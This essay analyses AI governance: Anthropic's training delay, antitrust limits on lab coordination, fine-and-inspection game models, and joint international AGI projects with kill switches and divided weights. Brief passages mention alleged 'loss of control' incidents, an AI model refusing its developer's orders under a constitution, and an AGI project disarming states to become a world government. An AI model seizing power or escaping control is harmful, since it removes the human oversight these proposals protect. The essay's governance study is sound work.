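On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The delay was not a response to an incident, nor was it conditional on rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others.

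Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing in October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. That risk only gives Anthropic a reason to describe the delay honestly, though, and the company could still have ended it early.

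Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint depends on rivals. If a company with a 90-day lead stopped all progress for 14 days while its rivals continued, it would lose about a sixth of its lead, and a 90-day stop would eliminate it. The actual loss would be smaller because other research can continue during the wait, but a company would still lose much less from a long wait if its rivals had to wait too.

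According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The statement had no threshold, timetable or enforcer, so a rival couldn't tell what would count as a breach or respond to one.

### When coordination looks like a cartel

Companies that want to slow down together also face competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models, they would be limiting supply, much as a cartel does.

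A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Companies can more easily justify sharing test methods or adopting a common safety standard, because they can still compete on price and quality.

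An AI company may slow down on its own, but publicly offering to do so if its rivals follow could cause legal trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which produced advertising inserts for newspapers, of inviting its rival to collude after its chief executive told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. An offer to delay an unsafe model is different from an offer to end a price war, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

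Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect established companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

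The critics are right that a shared delay would suit the leader. If every company stopped for six months, one with a three-month lead would still have it afterwards. A company that was behind would lose six months in which it might have caught up, so it would have more reason to object. This is a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the length of a delay, though it doesn't show that a delay is unnecessary.

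Competition law also makes an agreement harder to sustain once companies have made it. The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's study could compensate members in secret, but if AI companies paid a rival for revenue it lost by delaying a model, or exchanged detailed development plans, they would almost certainly strengthen the legal case against them.

A law requiring every company to wait would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei's September essay called regulation the most effective method. This would be third-party enforcement, which depends on whether the enforcer has the means and the will to act.

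### Fines that deter cheating but discourage joining

A scheme with fines has to make companies want to join as well as comply. A simple model shows how these aims can conflict. A company can stay outside and get 0, join and follow the rules, or join and cheat. Let V be the value of membership, C the cost of following the rules, G the extra gain from cheating and H the cost of hiding it. The fine is F. A cheat pays it with probability *p*, and an honest company pays it by mistake with probability *m*. The payoffs are:

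- Following the rules: V − C − *m*F
- Cheating: V + G − H − *p*F

Following the rules is better than cheating when

(*p* − *m*)F > G + C − H,

and better than staying out when

V − C > *m*F.

A larger fine makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, because honest companies also risk paying it. Suppose V is 48, C is 20, G is 35 and H is 10. The table shows how the range of workable fines depends on the quality of inspections.

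| Chance of fining a cheat | Chance of fining an honest company | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 102 | 467 |
| 30% | 6% | 188 | 467 |
| 50% | 20% | 150 | 140 |
| 30% | 15% | 300 | 187 |

No fine works in the last two rows because any fine large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest companies out of the agreement. Better inspections are more useful than larger fines because they deter cheating without putting honest companies at greater risk.

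The result also depends on how much of the industry the scheme covers. The model assumes that membership becomes more valuable as coverage grows, so V is 80 at full coverage, 48 at 60% and 24 at 30%. At 30%, with inspections as accurate as those in the first row, deterring cheats would still take a fine above 102, but honest companies would refuse to join if the fine were above 67. The scheme needs to cover about a third of the industry before any fine can work, so it may have trouble getting started, as a climate club would.

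Like a state, a company in a voluntary scheme could leave instead of paying a fine of 102, and lose only the 48 that membership was worth. A court or regulator would have to collect a fine of that size. The law can also make staying out less attractive, for example by requiring companies to join before selling in a country.

### Companies under several governments

Companies that operate in many countries can move some of their activities away from strict regulators. They can train models elsewhere, put researchers in another office or delay a product's release in one market. But they also have to answer to the governments of the countries where they sell their models.

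The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose models there, wherever they train them. The maximum fine for breaking its rules on such models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The threat also depends on how much the European market is worth to the company. If it earns €1 billion a year in profit there and expects complying to cost more than that, it may leave.

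A regulator also needs to find the violation. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated just €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the AI Act. It also says that the British government originally gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, less than the largest developers spend in a week. In the model, a regulator short of money and experts has a low *p*, so even a very large fine may not deter much.

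Having several regulators can partly offset this weakness, because a company that persuades one not to act still faces the others. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that claim yet, but the case doesn't depend on Washington's willingness to act. Evidence from one court case could also help regulators elsewhere.

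State law can make a voluntary promise binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But a company can respond by promising less in that framework. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy. If the legal document is less demanding, the company can break its more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

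Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that became public in October. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of very serious harm. An Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws. A single set of rules would be easier to follow, but it would leave the public dependent on one enforcer.

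### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. Under it, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The political economist Andrew Hall argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that this document does not bind the company, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. If Claude refused an order, citing the constitution, Anthropic could retrain it to obey.

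Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who supported religious tolerance and opposed torture. No institution made Frederick's successors share his views or continue his policies. A company's values could likewise change with a new chief executive or new owners. This became a more immediate concern for Anthropic when it went public in November 2026.

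Companies already have boards, shareholders and legal duties. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is eventually supposed to choose a majority of its board. Hall thinks these checks may not be enough, because a company with a decisive lead in AI could become too powerful for regulators or competitors to restrain. This is the breakout problem inside a country, so any effective limits have to exist before the company gains that lead.

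Another reply is that the power to rewrite a rule doesn't make the rule useless. Britain's Parliament can change the constitution by passing an ordinary law, but a government that tried to cancel an election would meet fierce resistance. A company's published promises could work the same way if employees were ready to quit or customers were ready to stop buying when it broke them. Hall's objection is still strong where nobody has both the information and the power to respond to a broken promise. Anthropic changed its promise about safety levels and later dropped its pledge to pause, so publishing these promises was not enough to preserve them.

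A company might also say that it can't accept limits while its rivals have none. Hall suggests that Anthropic could commit to accepting outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, on the condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. He also thinks a company that moved first might pressure others to follow, and might attract researchers who worry about the concentration of power. The spread of embedded evaluators gives this some support, but a company gives up much less by letting outsiders observe it than by letting them stop a product.

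As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal discussions. The board, or a petition by employees, could delay a release by 90 days for an independent review. A contract could make the board's powers enforceable in court, but it would have to prevent Anthropic from replacing members it disliked and give someone outside the company the right to sue if Anthropic released a model despite a delay. Otherwise Anthropic could ignore the board whenever it thought a release was worth the embarrassment.

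## AI developers owned by several countries

If several countries jointly owned an AI developer, each would have some control over it. Today most governments have little influence over the leading AI companies, which are based in other countries. The partners would contribute money, chips or political consent early on, when the project needed them. The host state, where the project has its main assets, might later be able to seize it and continue alone. It can promise not to, but this is the commitment problem again, because the host would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed the partners' help.

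### The obsolescing bargain

Foreign mining companies have long faced the same danger. A government with copper but no capital to mine it has to offer a company good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, which it can't move, the government can raise its taxes or take the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in 1971. Governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their holdings between 1960 and 1976, according to *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990). Rich countries can also change the terms. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

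Even so, those 1,535 firms held only 4.4% of the foreign-owned business assets in the countries concerned. A host that seizes one investment may lose the next, and this can be enough to restrain it. Suppose a joint project produces 1 unit of value a year, of which the host receives a share *s*. If the host seizes the project, it gets the whole unit this year. In later years it gets *h*, the amount it can produce without its partners. Seizing doesn't pay when

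*s*/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δ*h*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *s* ≥ 1 − δ + δ*h*. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| What the host could produce alone (*h*) | Smallest share that keeps it from seizing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

A host that depends entirely on its partners will accept a tenth of the output, but it will require all of it if it can do everything alone. Patience lowers the required share only a little, since even a perfectly patient host wants at least *h*.

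Investors have found ways to keep a host dependent. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the best contract starts with a small investment and postpones much of the host's income, so that the host has more to lose over time. Chemical companies built their plants in stages so that they had something new to offer whenever a government pressed them. Eden, Lenway and Schuler report in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004) that Vernon's theory fits manufacturing much less well than mining, because manufacturers can keep supplying new technology. Foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained bargaining power after they arrived, as local firms came to depend on them.

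Punishing a host after it has seized something is harder. The United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 because it had nationalised the property of three oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the other foreign petrol businesses, since it had no more aid to lose. Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that investment treaties now protect companies from governments that want to renegotiate. But a tribunal can't collect more compensation than a host is willing to pay, so this protection also depends on the host wanting something from foreigners.

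A joint AI project could be as secure as the Mexican car industry as long as the host needed foreign chips, money and researchers. But the AGI that the partners helped fund might learn to design the chips, run the factories and do the research. That would push *h* towards 100%, and the host would no longer need the partners.

### Two joint projects

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, is the most hopeful precedent. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that made Intelsat the network's owner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why each side wanted the agreement. The American government wanted a quick success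 in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network that served only rich countries. The Europeans wanted access to the technology and a say in how the network worked. They considered threatening to build their own network, but lacked the technology.

Members invested capital, earned a return on it and had free access to Intelsat's inventions. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if a dispute lasted more than 60 days. Canada,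 Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

The interim agreement prohibited members from setting up rival regional systems and required them to negotiate a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and created a procedure for approving separate systems. The Soviet Union had launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Competition from Intelsat's own members hurt it more, first from national satellites, then from regional ones and finally from fibre-optic cables. Intelsat had to charge all customers the same prices, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. By then the Cold War had ended, and the United States had less reason to seek support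 from developing countries. With little support left among rich members, Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The host therefore gave up its majority peacefully, but it had little to gain by refusing. A global network is of little use without ground stations and callers in other countries, so *h* was low. Everyone also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Intelsat shows that shared ownership can work while the host needs its partners, but it does not show what happens when the host can do without them.

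During the Second World War, Britain and Canada worked with the United States on the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. According to a State Department record, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised at Hyde Park in 1944 that full collaboration on atomic energy would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the bill had at first offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. By the time it became law, its restrictions covered civilian as well as military data. Britain then had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

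This is only one case, and the promise was weaker than a treaty because two leaders had made it without Congress. But the case is closer than Intelsat to what partners in an AI project would fear. The host's partners had contributed early to a military technology, and the host broke the agreement within about a year of learning that the technology worked.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill tries to prevent a repeat of this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. He proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would pay one or more companies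 to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that stop training frontier models. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

| Device | Defection it is meant to deter |
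|---|---|
| Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | The United States uses its majority to set the AI's goals or release models alone |
| Half of the data centres are outside the United States | The United States takes over the whole project |
| All founders have access to kill switches in the data centres | The United States runs the half on its territory after seizing it |
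| Each founder holds part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and two-thirds of founders must agree to decrypt them | The United States runs or copies the model without its partners |
| Members ban frontier training outside the project | A member builds a rival system |
| Countries in good standing get cheap access to AI, a share of profits, trade in AI products and promises to respect their sovereignty | An outsider races, steals the model or attacks the project |

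Forethought thinks the United States might accept these limits in return for money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own system. The United States would still decide most questions by itself, so the partners would be asking it to give up little.

The voting rules would restrain the United States less than they seem to. The other members together have at most 48% of the votes. Under the draft treaty attached to the proposal, enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so they could never win a vote to enforce it against the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders also agree, but the draft treaty leaves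 that out, along with the kill switches and the divided weights.

### If the host no longer needs its partners

The physical safeguards matter most once AGI can replace what the partners contribute. Suppose the host can produce everything alone, and the project's output is proportional to its data centres. If all the data centres are on its territory, the host would gain by seizing them, getting 100% of the output instead of its 52% share. If half are abroad, it would get 50% until it could replace the missing half, which is only slightly less than 52%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the host would still gain by seizing the data centres on its territory if it could replace the others within 30 years.

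If the kill switches also stop the host's own half, the host gains nothing from seizing the rest until it has rebuilt, and seizing is worthwhile only if rebuilding takes six years or less. This is a much stronger deterrent, but the host might rebuild that quickly with AGI's help. Keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from the host would slow the rebuilding, which is a good reason to include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Forethought leaves Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

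The location of the data centres should therefore depend on how the members divide the profits. If a later agreement cut the American share of profits to 40%, as Intelsat's did with the American share of votes, half of the data centres would be worth more to the United States than its share of the whole project. The partners would need to move some data centres out of the United States before the cut took effect.

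These figures leave out the possibility that the partners could pull ahead while the host rebuilt. Decrypting the weights would take six votes, so the eight other founders could do it without the United States, while the United States would need five of them to agree. If the partners kept their half running, even a year's delay could put the host at a serious disadvantage. However, the United States would also have access to the kill switches and could shut down the partners' half in return. A host might also copy the weights from a working data centre, because a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run.

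It's also hard to decide how many countries should have to agree before a kill switch works. If one is enough, any founder could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. If nearly all must agree, the host needs to win over only a few. Suppose each of the eight partners has a 50% chance of being willing to act after a seizure and a 5% chance each year of wanting to shut the project down for some other reason. If they decide independently, the results are:

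| Partners that must agree | Chance the switch works after a seizure | Chance of an unjustified shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34% |
| 2 | 96% | 6% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 14% | Almost zero |

Three looks best with these invented numbers, but real partners would not decide independently. An ally that relied on American protection might hesitate, and its hesitation could discourage the others. The host could also avoid an open seizure by offering to keep paying the partners half of their old share. They might accept, because they would lose that income if they used the switch. The host could then offer less the following year.

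### Shareholders instead of governments

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that would rely more on property rights than on a new international body. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom mentions a possible limit of 20% for any one country. The host country would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom thinks the industry already roughly fits this model, partly because anyone can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although a few people hold the controlling stakes.

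Wide ownership is meant to protect the companies by giving powerful people a personal reason to defend them. A senator whose friends and donors own shares will probably be less keen on nationalisation, and a foreign government that shares in the profits has less reason to race the companies or sabotage them. Bostrom also argues that wide ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. Share ownership is very unequal, but he estimates that ownership of a government project would be even more unequal.

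Bostrom thinks that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the partners then have no remedy in American courts. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. But Bostrom's own example of a broken treaty shows how little compensation can achieve. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 but seized the land less than ten years later, after people found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the tribe about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

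An AI company's foreign owners could end up in a similar position. The Constitution lets the government take property if it pays, so a host could buy out the shareholders at a price set by its own courts and keep control of the AGI. According to Eden and colleagues, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile, and it received nearly full compensation when the government nationalised its copper mines in 1971. Anaconda, which had no such allies in Chile, received nothing. This suggests that alliances could help an AI company's foreign owners get compensation, but might not stop the host from taking the company.

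A host government could also divide the shareholders. Suppose Americans own 60% of the company and foreigners own 40%. If the government takes the foreigners' shares and gives them to the American owners in proportion to their holdings, each American's stake grows by two-thirds. As in Weingast's game, the ruler attacks one group and pays the other. American shareholders would have a reason to resist only if they feared being next, and Bostrom relies on that fear when he says seizures could unravel the property rights that protect everyone.

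Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. Bostrom suggests that some shares could have 1,000 votes each while ordinary shares have one. If founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each and the public held the other 99%, the founders would have 91% of the votes. People worldwide could share the profits and still have almost no say in what the company built.

One reader of Bostrom's paper, who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic for fear of adding to the danger from AI, objected that the model would reward founders and investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax large gains more heavily, but that taking them retroactively would break the rules under which people had invested. Another reader doubted that the model could work in China, where investors have weaker protection. Bostrom accepted that this made a Chinese version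 less likely, though not less desirable. A third asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that both the company and the host government could block a dangerous system, whereas a government project would have only one check.

### Limits, consensus and adaptation

A joint project would meet Mittal and Weingast's limit condition at the start only if it protected what the host, the chip suppliers and the leading AI companies value most, because each of them could wreck it. MacAskill's plan gives the United States a majority and the suppliers some influence, while Bostrom's lets the companies keep their businesses. Both plans could therefore meet the condition at first, although MacAskill's doesn't guarantee Taiwan a place.

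China is a harder case, because it could race the project or sabotage it from outside. MacAskill's plan reserves 10% of the project for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9%. It could buy more, but that would still be a small return for giving up its own frontier models. The plan's promise to respect China's sovereignty would be worth far more, if China could rely on it. Bostrom would let China buy up to a fifth of the company, but he doesn't expect this alone to persuade rivals to stop.

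Once AGI can replace the partners' contributions, either plan can meet the condition much more easily. Only the host, or whoever controls the AGI, could still overthrow the arrangement, and protecting what the host values most could mean letting it take everything. The partners would stay protected only if they could still stop the data centres or get ahead with their own.

The consensus condition requires the parties to agree on what counts as a violation. MacAskill's draft has one clear line, a ban on unapproved training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. Sending soldiers into a data centre would also be an unmistakable violation. But Bostrom lists many lawful ways the American government already controls defence companies. It can restrict what foreigners may know, limit foreign shareholders' votes and make companies fill its orders first. Each step could look like a sensible security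 measure, so the partners might disagree about when to resist. Both plans would be stronger if they listed which uses of these powers would count as seizure. The list would matter even more after AGI, when the partners might have only days to respond.

The comparison with Intelsat is most misleading on adaptive efficiency. MacAskill's draft copies Intelsat's interim agreement and promises a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's partners could expect better terms by waiting because the American lead was shrinking. The host of an AI project could be at its strongest when talks on the permanent agreement began, and it could veto any terms it disliked. The partners would do better to settle the permanent shares before AGI, or to release chips in small batches while the talks continued. But batches give the partners leverage only until the host has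 enough chips to make its own, and a host that knows which delivery is the last one it needs can wait for it.

Bostrom's model adapts more easily at first, because investors can trade shares and governments can change regulations without a new treaty. But the host country controls most of those regulations, so the same flexibility would help it force out foreign owners later. Bostrom presents the model as a temporary arrangement and hopes that people will have superintelligent advisers by the time they need a permanent one.

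### When the project becomes a government

A successful project could become too powerful for any outside government to control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen if AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other states without bloodshed, which would in effect make whoever controlled it a world government. Forethought considers this speculative, because progress might be slow enough for competitors to catch up, but thinks no one can rule it out.

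This possibility counts against both plans. Shareholders never chose a company's directors to govern the world, and a chief executive whose AGI obeyed only him could ignore the board. Forethought therefore prefers a project led by several governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also prefers a coalition of democracies to one of all countries, partly because it thinks a global democracy might be more open to authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

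The founding members have only about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give several countries a say. Forethought argues that the largest gain comes from moving from one ruler to a group of democracies representing hundreds of millions of people, and that including everyone else would add much less. This may be true of the range of moral views the project would consider, but it is a poor answer to people outside the group, who would have to obey a government they could not vote out. The eight smaller founders also would not be much of a check on the United States if it could decide ordinary questions alone and had found a way round the kill switches.

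Forethought also wants each country's share of the votes to be fixed in advance, because if each person had one vote, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It accepts that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. The members would then need to revise the shares, and those with too many votes could refuse.

MacAskill's draft treaty would also restrict the AI, by requiring that its guiding rules not make it loyal to any one country or person. If this worked and the host seized the project, the system would refuse to serve the host alone, even after the host no longer needed its partners' chips or money. But the host could try to retrain the system, and the partners would have to make sure in advance that it had no hidden loyalties.
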